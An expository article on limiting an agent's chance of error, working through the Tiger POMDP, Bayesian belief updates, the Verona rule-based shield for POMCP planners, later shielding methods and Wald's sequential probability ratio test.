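# Limits on an agent's chance of error: minimum-confidence rules and other risk bounds in sequential decisions

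## What it means to limit an agent's chance of error

Some safety rules for robots and software agents forbid an action only while the chance of a mistake is too high. For example, a delivery robot may cross the road only if it estimates at least a 99% chance that no car is coming. A diagnostic program may name a disease only if its confidence is above a stated level, and must otherwise refer the patient to a doctor. Here, an "agent" is any system that chooses actions one after another, and an "error" is any outcome the rule is meant to avoid, such as a collision, a wrong answer or a harmful command.

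A plain prohibition needs only a list of forbidden actions. A limit on the chance of error also needs a probability, so the agent must be able to compute one and improve it by making more observations. Researchers usually introduce these ideas with a toy problem about a tiger.

### Two doors

An agent faces two closed doors, one with a treasure behind it and the other with a tiger. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the treasure door earns a reward of 10, while opening the tiger door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and the growl seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time. In the version described in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), a new round begins after the agent opens a door, with the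 tiger again behind one of the two at random.

The hidden state is the side the tiger is on, which matters but which the agent cannot see. The agent's observation is a growl from the left or from the right. Its belief is the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, given everything it has observed so far.

An agent's belief includes its confidence as well as its best guess. In the Tiger problem, an agent that is 51% sure the tiger is on the left has the same best guess as one that is 99% sure, but the two should behave very differently. MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), a set of lecture notes, warns against the shortcut of treating the most likely state as if it were certain. An agent that did this would never listen for the tiger, because it would act as if it already knew where the tiger was.

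### Working out the belief

The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the first growl comes from the left. If the tiger is on the left, the product is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425; if it is on the right, the product is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Dividing 0.425 by the sum of the two products, 0.5, gives 0.85, so the agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left.

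After a second growl from the left, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Dividing the first by their sum, 0.745, gives a belief of about 97.0%. After a third, the products are 0.9698 × 0.85 = 0.8243 and 0.0302 × 0.15 = 0.0045, and the belief rises to 99.5%.

Suppose the agent has reached 97% and then hears a growl from the right. The products are 0.9698 × 0.15 = 0.1455 for the left and 0.0302 × 0.85 = 0.0257 for the right, so the belief drops to 0.1455 / 0.1712 = 0.85. The contrary reading exactly cancels one earlier reading, and a second contrary reading would take the agent back to 50%. After a single growl, the chance that the next one contradicts it is about one in four.

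Each growl from the left multiplies the odds in favour of "left" by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number, so opposite growls cancel. The agent's confidence therefore depends only on how many more growls came from one side than the other, not on their order or total. For example, five growls from the left and three from the right leave the agent exactly as sure as two from the left and none from the right.

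| Lead of one side's readings | Odds that the tiger is on that side | Belief | Chance that opening the other door is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 3 | 182 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the calculation is short. When an action can change the world, the agent must first update its belief to reflect the action's likely effects, before accounting for what it observes. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot thinks each of those three equally likely and tries to move east. The move works 90% of the time and otherwise sends the robot west, except that a wall at either end keeps it in place. If the robot then does not see the goal, it can rule out the third square, and its belief becomes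 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth.

### Policies, and actions that buy information

A policy is a rule that says which action to take for each belief. The agent doesn't need to remember past observations to follow one, because the belief already contains all the information from its history that bears on the present state. The set-up (states, actions, rewards, observations and the probabilities that connect them) is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of step-by-step decisions when the true state is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

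Listening is an information-gathering action, which the agent takes to learn about the hidden state. A POMDP has no special category for such actions. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action both affects the world and provides information. For example, stopping to ask the way delays a robot, and driving on may show it that it is in a dead end. In an example from the MIT notes, a robot at a junction doesn't know which side holds a reward of +100 and which holds −100. It could find out from a map in another part of the corridor. Walking to the map brings no reward in itself and takes the robot away from the prize, but is clearly sensible.

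Suppose an agent in front of the doors tries only to maximize its expected reward and has one action left. Let p be the probability that the door it is considering hides the treasure. Opening that door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, or 110p − 100, while listening is worth −1. The two are equal at p = 0.9, so the agent opens the door if p is above 90% and listens if it is below.

The best policy is more cautious when the agent has a longer future. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should listen until one side leads by two, when it is 97% sure where the tiger is. If it hears correctly only 65% of the time, it should wait for a lead of five. Morton, Dowson and Pagnoncelli (2026), in *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs*, solved a version in which the good door lets the agent escape the room, so it has no reason to hurry on to another treasure. Their policy waits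 for a lead of three. In one of 100 runs, the agent heard three false growls in a row and opened the door to the tiger, which is about the error rate to expect when it acts on a belief of 99.5%.

### Hard constraints and penalties

Nobody specified a level of safety for any of these policies. The 90% that appears when one action is left results from the rewards of 10, −100 and −1. If the treasure were worth 100 and the tiger were just as dangerous as before, opening a door at random would be worth 0 on average, which is better than the −1 for listening. An agent with one action left would then open a door without listening, at a 50% risk of meeting the tiger.

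The −100 is a penalty within the reward, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable policy must meet, however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) imposes one on this problem by requiring the agent to be at least 90% sure before it opens a door. The size of the treasure doesn't affect when the rule lets the agent open a door. The constraint is hard because the agent must always obey it, but an agent that does so can still open the door with the tiger behind it.

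Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that in machine learning a penalty, even a large one, often does not have the same effect as a limit. In their small example, the goal is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos(x) is as small as possible while sin(x) stays at or below a limit, say 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the right answer is the x at which sin(x) is exactly 0.5. Replacing the limit with a penalty of size c means minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x), and no value of c gives that answer. For any c below 1 the best x is π/2, which ignores the limit, and for any c above 1 the best x is 0, which gives up all of the possible gain.

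Whether a suitable penalty coefficient exists depends on the shapes of the objective and the constraint. When both are convex (bowl-shaped), one generally exists, but someone still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce a case in which the search for a workable penalty took seven full training runs. The task was to train a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero.

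Their other complaint is about accountability, which seems to me the most important one for safety rules. An outsider can check a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the rule. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept, though, that a penalty may suit a mere preference better, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may meet a constraint on its training data and miss it on new data.

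Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint can forbid every action the agent would otherwise take, so the agent needs a fallback action. A fallback is easy to find in the two-door problem, because listening is always allowed.

### What the ten per cent refers to

"No more than a 10% chance of error" has at least three readings, which can require quite different behaviour. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds of the Tiger problem and so opens ten doors.

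If the limit applies to each act, every opening must carry a risk of 10% or less. A lead of two is enough, since its risk is 3%. But risk can still accumulate under this rule. If every opening carried a 10% risk, the chance of meeting the tiger at least once in ten rounds would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

If the limit applies to the average risk across acts, the agent may open five of ten doors after a single growl, at a 15% risk, and the other five at a lead of two. The average risk is 9%, which is within the limit, although the first five openings would have broken the per-act rule.

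If the limit applies to the whole run, the chance of meeting the tiger at least once in the ten rounds must be at most 10%. A lead of two is then not enough, because a 3% risk in each round gives a 26% chance of at least one error. A lead of three lowers that chance to about 5%.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety limit for agents that learn by trial and reward. Some apply at every step and others to the run as a whole. One of the most popular is a cap on the expected total of some safety cost over a run, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward and is therefore convenient to work with. Such a cap does not guarantee that every run stays within it, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for its own limit of this type.

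Limiting the expected number of failures is different from limiting the probability of any failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots and collisions. For example, over 100 runs each, one robot might collide once in each of ten runs while another collides ten times in a single run. Both average 0.1 collisions per run, but the first fails in 10% of its runs and the second in 1%. The probability of any failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, so capping the expected number at 0.1 keeps the probability at or below 10%. But the cap also rules out some policies that meet the 10% limit, such as one that fails in 5% of runs but several times in each of those runs.

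### Whose probability

The source of the probability is also ambiguous. It may be the agent's own belief, or a frequency that an outside observer measures by counting how often the agent is right.

In the Tiger problem, the agent's confidence matches how often it is right, but only because it has a correct model of its own hearing. If it assumes that it hears correctly 85% of the time when the true figure is 65%, then at a lead of two it will be 97% sure but right only 78% of the time. It would pass a 90% rule applied to its belief and fail one applied to how often it is actually right.

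Calibration closes this gap. An agent is calibrated if the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct with probability p, which is how *CALIBER* (2026) defines the term for language models. About 90% of the claims a calibrated agent makes with 90% confidence should therefore be right.

Current AI models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI models that answer questions, compared the two, with confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 94.5 on average and was right 94.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 98.5 on average and was right 82.9% of the time. In a harder condition that the audit labels "buried", Fable 5 was also overconfident, with 88.9% correct at an average confidence of 93.5.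 GPT-5.6-sol put almost all of its answers in the top band, so a rule that let it answer only when at least 90% confident would have stopped very few of them, and about one in six of the answers it gave would have been wrong.

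## Opening a door only when at least 90% sure

The rule against opening a door below 90% confidence comes from 2021 work by Mazzi and colleagues at the University of Verona. They wanted a check on a planning program that usually decides well but whose reasoning is very hard to inspect. In their method, a person writes the general form of a rule for sensible behaviour, a solver fills in the numbers from the program's past decisions, and a shield blocks later decisions that break the rule.

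### A planner that works by simulation

The program is POMCP, short for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. Exact Bayesian updating is slow when there are very many possible states, so POMCP represents its belief with many particles, each a guess at the hidden state. In the Tiger experiments it keeps 32,768 particles. If about 27,850 of them have the tiger on the left, the planner's belief in "left" is 85%.

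In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023), the planner chooses each action by simulating possible futures. For each simulation, it draws one particle at random, treats it as the true state, and picks actions while a simulator supplies the observations and rewards. It then adds the simulated steps to a tree of possible futures and updates the average reward of each action along the path. After thousands of simulations, it takes the action with the best average, receives a real observation, updates its particles and starts again.

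The planner's belief affects these averages because the planner samples particles in proportion to how many represent each tiger position. When the belief that a door is safe is 85%, about 15% of the simulated openings of that door reveal the tiger.

The planner also has to choose which actions to simulate more. It scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of c × √(ln N / n), and tries the one with the highest score. N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, and n is the number that went on to try this action. Rarely tried actions get a large bonus, so a few unlucky results don't rule them out for good. The designer has to set c by hand, and it should be about as large as the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, which is 110 in the Tiger problem.

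POMCP chooses actions only for the beliefs it encounters and never produces a complete policy, so an inspector can't read through one to check that the agent never opens a door when less than 90% sure. Its risk estimates can also be inaccurate if it runs too few simulations or if c is wrong.

### A rule with blanks in it

The person supervising the planner writes a rule template, which is a rule with some of its numbers left blank. For the Tiger problem, the template has three parts:

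- Listen when the probability of treasure is at most x₁ for the right door and at most x₂ for the left.
- Open the right door when the probability that it hides the treasure is at least x₃.
- Open the left door when the probability that it hides the treasure is at least x₄.

The supervisor adds that the two sides should be treated alike, so x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄. The supervisor also adds the 90% rule, which requires x₃ to be greater than 0.9.

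To set the thresholds, Mazzi and colleagues recorded the planner's belief and action at each step of 1,000 runs. Every recorded step puts conditions on the thresholds. If the planner opened the right door at 97%, then x₃ should be no higher than 0.97. If it listened at 85%, then x₃ should be above 0.85. A solver called Z3 looks for thresholds that break as few of these conditions as possible while always satisfying the symmetry and the 0.9 floor. This kind of problem is called MAX-SMT (maximum satisfiability modulo theories).

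The method can therefore learn from a record that contains mistakes. Suppose a faulty planner once opened a door at 50% confidence. Only a threshold of 0.5 or lower would be consistent with that decision, and the floor rules out such a threshold, so the solver counts the step as an exception.

The floor matters most when the planner is unreliable. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Mazzi fitted a similar rule to a simulated robot that collects rocks, some of them worthless, and set no minimum for how sure the robot must be that a rock is valuable. When the planner ran 262,144 simulations per decision, the fitted threshold was 0.835. With 4,096 simulations, it fell to 0.62 because the solver had fitted the rule to a less reliable planner. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) added a floor of 0.8. The fitted threshold for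 4,096 simulations was then 0.80, and 135 recorded pickups fell short of it, up from 58 in the thesis.

### Why the 90% rule gives 97% confidence

The agent's confidence jumps from 85% to 97%, so any opening threshold above 85% and up to 96.9% makes it wait until one side leads by two observations. The actual error rate is then about 3%, less than a third of the 10% that the rule seems to allow. Although extra listening is penalised, raising the requirement from 86% to 96% would not add any here.

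All thresholds between 0.90 and 0.97 fit the record equally well, so the solver picks the one closest to the beliefs at which the planner opened a door. The companion paper that introduced the fitting method, *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), reports a rule fitted to one record from a badly tuned planner. The rule is to listen up to 0.847 and open from 0.966. These numbers are close to the exact beliefs of 85% and 97%, which the particles only approximate, and the record contains no belief between them.

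### From the rule to the shield

A shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. At each real step, this shield checks every action against the current belief. It keeps an action if the template has no rule for it, if the belief satisfies the rule, or if the belief misses the rule by a small margin. POMCP then runs its simulations as usual, except that each must begin with one of the remaining actions.

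If the rules forbid every action, the shield allows only a fallback that the designer specified in advance, which in this example is listening. Mazzi and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that most tasks have a fallback, such as waiting for more data or doing something with low risk and low reward. That is plausible for a slow warehouse robot, but less so for a car on a motorway, where stopping can cause an accident.

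With the thresholds from the companion paper, the Tiger shield never needs its fallback. When the agent is 50% or 85% sure where the tiger is, the shield's rules allow listening and forbid opening a door. At 97%, they allow opening the likelier door and forbid listening. The shield leaves exactly one action at every belief the agent can reach, so the planner's judgement doesn't affect the outcome.

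### The margin around the rule

The small margin exists because a fitted rule is only approximate. If a rule lets a robot go fast when the risk of collision is below 5%, Mazzi and colleagues argue, the shield should certainly stop it at 40%, but 5.2% may be acceptable. They measure how far a belief is from the rule with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. For two doors, the distance between a belief of p and a belief of q is

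√[(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²] / √2.

The shield draws 1,000 random beliefs that satisfy the rule and accepts a new belief if its distance to the nearest of them is below 0.10.

How strict the shield is depends on where the solver put the threshold. An agent that has heard one growl is 85% sure. If the threshold were 0.90, the two differences in the formula would be 0.922 − 0.949 = −0.027 and 0.387 − 0.316 = 0.071, which give a distance of 0.054. The shield would then let the agent open the door at a 15% risk of meeting the tiger. The margin would reach down to a belief of 80%.

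| Fitted opening threshold | Distance from a belief of 85% | May the agent open at 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 0.936 | 0.100 | Borderline |
| 0.966 | 0.150 | No |
| 0.97 | 0.158 | No |

With the fitted threshold of 0.966, the shield blocks opening a door at 85% belief, as intended. This result depends on the solver's tie-break, which puts the threshold next to the observed openings. Mazzi's thesis calls such a rule "strict" and also describes a "loose" rule, whose threshold is as far from those openings as the record and the supervisor's requirements allow. For the Tiger problem, a loose threshold would be just above 0.90. With the same margin, the shield would then allow opening a door at 85% belief, a 15% risk of error.

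The 90% minimum is therefore a hard constraint on the fitted threshold, but not on the belief at which the agent acts. Even the strict threshold of 0.966 lets the agent act on beliefs as low as about 89.7%. No belief in the Tiger problem falls between that value and 90%, but one could in a task where evidence arrives in smaller steps. A designer who wants to enforce the 90% minimum could set the margin to zero for the dangerous action, or separately check that the belief is at least 90% after applying the margin.

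### A planner with a fault in it

To test the shield, Mazzi and colleagues deliberately set c too low. Suppose 1,000 simulations have reached some point and only 10 of them tried a certain action. With c at 110, that action's bonus is about 91, so the planner will try it again even if its average is 50 below the leading action's. With c at 40, the bonus is about 33 and the planner leaves the action alone. The planner can then settle on a bad action early and never correct the mistake. Mazzi and colleagues chose this fault because it is easy to make and causes errors only occasionally, which makes it hard to notice.

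They ran the planner 1,000 times at each of four settings, fitted a shield to each record, and ran the planner again at the same setting with the shield. A run ended when the agent opened a door or after ten steps.

| c | Average return without shield | Average return with shield | Decisions the shield changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| 80 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 4 |
| 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
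| 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |

With c at 110, the planner already made the same decisions as an exact solution of the problem, and the shield never interfered. With c at 40, the planner often opened a door without listening, and the shield raised the average return from a loss to the full return. The solver recovered the right rule even though, according to the companion paper, about 24% of the recorded decisions at this setting were wrong.

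The returns with the shield are identical because the shield fixes every decision. The identical returns also indicate that the margin did no harm in these runs. If any fitted threshold had been low enough to let the agent open at 85%, the faulty planners would probably have done so sometimes, and their returns would have differed.

Mazzi and colleagues report that all three improvements are statistically significant, but the one at c = 80 deserves little weight. It totals about 109 points over 1,000 runs, roughly what an agent gains by finding the treasure instead of the tiger once.

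At a 3% error rate, the agent should still open the tiger's door in about 30 of the 1,000 shielded runs. With rewards discounted by 5% per step, as in Mazzi's thesis, the expected return from opening at a lead of two is about 3.30. The measured return of 3.70 is consistent with that, given its published margin of 0.62.

### A robot that chooses its speed

The second experiment is a harder test, because its rule covers only one of the robot's actions. A simulated robot follows a path of eight segments, each of which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot doesn't know which, and its sensor is poor, reporting an obstacle 44% of the time in clear segments, 79% in lightly obstructed ones and 86% in heavily obstructed ones. On each short stretch of the path, it chooses to go slow, medium or fast. Higher speeds bring more reward, but a collision carries a penalty of 100. The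 robot never collides at slow speed, but at full speed the chance of a collision on a single stretch is 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed one and 25% in a heavily obstructed one.

The template allows full speed if the robot is at least x₁ sure that the segment is clear, if it gives heavy obstruction a probability of at most x₂, or if it is at least x₃ sure that the segment is clear and gives light obstruction a probability of at least x₄. Mazzi and colleagues required x₁ to be at least 0.9 and left the other three free. In the companion paper, the solver set x₁ at 0.910 and x₃ at 0.838 for a slightly mistuned planner. Because the 90% minimum applies to just one of the three conditions, a robot only 84% sure of a clear path could still go fast if most of the remaining probability was on light obstruction.

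The margin loosens the rule further. The method accepted one recorded fast move, made when the robot was 77.5% sure the segment was clear, because it was only 0.041 from satisfying the rule. That move had about a 5% chance of a collision. The method did flag a fast move with a risk of about 13%, made when the robot assigned the three conditions almost equal probabilities.

The correct value of c for this task is 103, and each row below covers 100 runs.

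| c | Average return without shield | Average return with shield | Decisions the shield changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 (correct) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

Here the shield helped even when c was correct. It changed only 7 of about 3,500 decisions, in cases where the simulations had not been enough to reveal the risk of going fast.

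At c = 50, the shield stepped in most often, but the gain was not statistically significant. The planner now also made bad decisions at low and medium speed, such as crawling along a clear path, and the shield had no rule against those. The results also varied widely from run to run. The gain was less than one point, compared with more than four at c = 90. It was the largest in relative terms, at 137%, only because the starting point was so close to zero.

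In their 2023 paper, Mazzi and colleagues replaced this robot's minimum confidence with a limit on collision risk. They multiplied the collision probability at each level of obstruction by the robot's belief in that level, added the results, and required the total at the fitted thresholds to stay below 5%. This is closer to what a designer cares about, since even a robot certain of a clear path can crash at full speed. But the new rule still joins its conditions with "or", so meeting one is enough. A robot certain of light obstruction gives heavy obstruction a probability of zero, which satisfies the second condition, so it could go fast at an 11% risk. The robot would rarely be that certain, because the sensor barely separates light from heavy obstruction, but the rule as written does not guarantee a risk below 5%.

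The limit also applies to each move separately. Over a run of about 35 moves, each with a 5% chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision would be 83%.

### What later shields changed

Researchers have since built shields with much stronger guarantees, mostly by dropping the percentage threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield tracks which hidden states are still possible, regardless of how likely each one is. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent can still avoid every bad state with certainty and reach the goal. The shield needs no probabilities, so a mistaken estimate of the sensor's accuracy can't invalidate its guarantee. The guarantee does depend on knowing which transitions between states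 can happen. If the rule is only to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, but it must not omit any that do.

Such a shield would never let an agent open either door in the Tiger problem, because the tiger could still be on the right no matter how many growls the agent hears from the left. When a task has unavoidable risk, the rule has to accept a small probability of failure. Mazzi and colleagues say this is why they keep probabilities in their rule.

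Sheng and colleagues applied the stricter kind of shield to POMCP and fixed a weakness that the 2021 paper had left for future work. The Verona shield restricts only the first action in each simulation, so the planner judges a permitted action partly by futures in which it later takes forbidden actions. Sheng and colleagues compared a shield of this type with one that checks every simulated action. In one task, a robot had to cross a nine-by-nine grid without hitting obstacles or running out of power. Without a shield, it entered unsafe states an average of 40 times per run. Both shields reduced that to zero, but the average return was −262 with the first-action shield and 905 with the full one. The researchers warn that the first-action shield can still miss a danger if no particle represents it.

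The 2023 Verona paper includes a shield for a danger that begins well before the failure itself. A robot with a limited battery has to decide at each charging station whether to stop and recharge. A rule that considered only the next move would act too late, because the battery may run out several moves later, between stations. The shield makes the robot recharge whenever its chance of reaching the next station falls below a fitted threshold of about 99%. With the worst-tuned planner, the shield raised the average return from 30 to 43.

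Shields that track possible states are still hard to scale. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of sets of possible states can grow exponentially with the number of ambiguous observations, and builds the shield out of smaller ones to keep the calculation manageable. Shields based on POMDPs also assume an agent that computes a belief before it acts. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) lists this among their limitations and instead uses conformal prediction, which builds answer sets from past examples with known answers so that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

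A shield can also be too cautious to be useful. Mazzi's thesis found that when the rock-collecting robot ran few simulations, it stopped picking up doubtful rocks but did not check them more carefully, so it left some potentially valuable ones behind. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compared two shields for groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. The more conservative shield restricted movement so much that trained agents did only slightly better than agents choosing at random among the actions it allowed.

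## How much evidence a confidence requirement costs

An agent that may not act until it is 90% sure must first gather enough observations to become that sure. In the 1940s, statisticians found the method that needs the fewest observations, on average, to reach a given level of reliability when there are only two possibilities. Their method gives exact figures for the two-door problem.

### Wald's test

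Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the question to the Second World War, when the US Navy fired two projectile designs in pairs to find out which was better. The standard procedure fixed the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and declared a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often tell much sooner and that the remaining rounds were a waste. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then analysts in a government statistics group at Columbia University, couldn't find a good rule for stopping early. They took the problem to Abraham Wald, who published his sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

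The statistician uses the test to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the tiger is on the left" and "the tiger is on the right". After each observation, the statistician calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything observed so far if the tiger is on the left, divided by its probability if the tiger is on the right. If the ratio reaches an upper boundary B, above 1, the statistician stops and accepts "left". If it falls to a lower boundary A, below 1, the statistician stops and accepts "right". Otherwise, the statistician takes another observation.

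*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows how the boundaries limit the errors. Every sequence of growls that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable with the tiger on the left as with the tiger on the right. Adding up all such sequences, the test must accept "left" at least B times as often when it is true as when it is false. Let α be the chance of accepting "left" when the tiger is on the right, and β the chance of accepting "right" when the tiger is on the left. Then

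α ≤ (1 − β) / B and β ≤ (1 − α) × A.

The designer can therefore set the two error rates separately, which is useful when one mistake is worse than the other. In the Tiger problem the two sides are alike, so α and β are equal. Setting B = 9 and A = 1/9 keeps both at or below 10%.

These are also the boundaries of the 90% rule. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side at the start, the likelihood ratio is the same as the odds in the agent's belief, and 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1. (A wrong starting belief would break this match.)

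The ratio overshoots 9, jumping from 5.7 to 32. An exercise in the notes bounds the effect of this overshoot. If a single observation can multiply the ratio by at most K, then α is at least (1 − β) / (K × B). With K = 5.7 and B = 9, the true error must lie between 1.9% and 10%, and its actual value is 3%.

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) shows that if another test's two error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test, it needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes describe this result as unexpectedly strong. It rules out even a test that needs fewer observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

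Wald's test can need far fewer observations than a test of fixed length. In another exercise in the notes, each observation points the right way two-thirds of the time, and the chance of error may be at most 5% in each direction. A fixed-length test needs 23 observations. Wald's test can stop when one direction leads by five observations, which takes about 14 observations on average and gives a 3% chance of error.

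The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the tester knows how probable each one is under both hypotheses. It also applies only to the average length of a test, so an unlucky run of Wald's test can last longer than the fixed test would have.

### Listens against errors

Suppose an agent in front of the two doors opens one as soon as one side leads by k growls. It opens only one door, and future rewards count as much as present ones. Each growl multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, so the chance of opening the tiger's door is

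e = 1 / (1 + (0.85 / 0.15)ᵏ).

To find the average number of listens, count the lead of the tiger's true side. Each listen raises that lead by one with probability 0.85 and lowers it by one with probability 0.15, an average gain of 0.7. When the agent stops, the lead is +k if the agent is right and −k if it is wrong, which averages k(1 − e) − ke, or k(1 − 2e). A result known as Wald's identity connects the two. It states that the average total equals the average number of steps times the average gain per step, even though the agent decides when to stop as it goes along. The average number of listens is therefore

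n = k(1 − 2e) / 0.7.

The agent gains 10 if it is right, loses 100 if it is wrong and loses 1 each time it listens, so its average return is 10 − 110e − n, where e is its chance of error and n is the average number of times it listens.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Chance of error | Average listens | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
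| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The row for a lead of two is easy to check without Wald's identity. The agent starts with no lead and listens twice. Both growls are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, and both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. Otherwise they cancel and the agent starts again. Each pair therefore produces a lead of two with probability 0.745, so the agent needs 1 / 0.745 = 1.34 pairs on average, or 2.7 listens. Its error rate is 0.0225 / 0.745, or 3.0%. The chance that it is still undecided after ten listens is 0.255⁵, about one in a thousand.

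A lead of three is best, which is also the lead used in the policy that Morton and colleagues computed with slightly discounted rewards. Raising the lead from two to three takes 1.55 more listens and reduces the expected loss from errors by 2.72. Raising it from three to four takes another 1.46 listens and reduces that loss by only 0.49.

In the version with repeated rounds, a lead of two is best, but only by a small margin. If the opening counts as a step, the agent earns about 1.08 per step with a lead of two and about 0.98 with a lead of three.

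With a sensor this good, each tenfold improvement in the odds of being right takes only about 1.9 more listens, however sure the agent already is. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes roughly as many listens as going from 90% to 99%, apart from rounding to whole growls.

### When the rule binds

The 90% rule is non-binding for this agent, meaning that it doesn't change the best policy. The rule forbids opening at a lead of zero or one, and the agent already does best by waiting for a lead of three. A non-binding rule can still be worth having as protection against a faulty planner, which is how the Verona shield produced its gains.

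Now suppose that each listen subtracts 3 from the return and the tiger subtracts only 20. The return becomes 10 − 30e − 3n. Opening after one growl, at 85% confidence, returns 10 − 4.5 − 3 = 2.5. Obeying the rule means waiting for a lead of two, which returns 10 − 0.9 − 8.1, or about 1.0. The rule now binds, and it reduces the error rate from 15% to 3% but cuts the agent's return by more than half. The lower error rate isn't worth that loss if the reward figures are right, but it may be if they understate the harm a tiger does, as a safety designer may well suspect.

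Whether the rule binds depends on the penalty for each listen relative to the gap in reward between the treasure and the tiger. Waiting for a lead of two instead of one takes 1.68 more listens and lowers the error rate by 12 percentage points. This raises the expected reward only if the penalty per listen is less than 0.12 / 1.68, or about 7.1%, of the gap. Repeating the calculation for the other steps gives the full range.

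| Cost of one listen, as a share of the gap | Best lead without the rule | What the 90% rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 1.6% | 3 | Nothing |
| 1.6% to 7.1% | 2 | Nothing |
| 7.1% to 35% | 1 | Makes the agent wait for a lead of 2 |
| Above 35% | 0 (opens at once) | Makes the agent wait for a lead of 2 |

In the original problem, a listen costs 1, which is 0.9% of the gap of 110. In the altered problem, it costs 3, which is 10% of the gap of 30. Doubling the original listening cost to 2 raises the share to 1.8% and lowers the best lead from three to two, but the rule still doesn't bind.

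Coleman derives the general form of the best policy. At each belief, the decision maker compares the expected loss from accepting each of the two hypotheses with the cost of one more observation plus the expected loss after it. The best policy always has two cut-offs on the belief, and the decision maker keeps observing while the belief is between them. A minimum-confidence rule also sets two cut-offs, but the designer chooses them without reference to the costs. The rule binds when its cut-offs are stricter than those of the best policy.

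### Weak sensors and deadlock

The number of listens needed to reach the required confidence rises steeply as the sensor gets worse. If the agent hears correctly only 60% of the time, each growl multiplies the odds by 1.5. A lead of five gives 88.4% confidence, which is too low, so the agent needs a lead of six, which gives 91.9%. The lead grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per listen, and the formula gives about 25 listens.

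| Sensor accuracy | Lead the 90% rule requires | Average listens | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 85% | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% |
| 70% | 3 | 6.4 | 7.3% |
| 60% | 6 | 25 | 8.1% |
| 55% | 11 | 88 | 9.9% |
| 51% | 55 | 2,200 | 10.0% |
| 50% | None is enough | No limit | Never opens |

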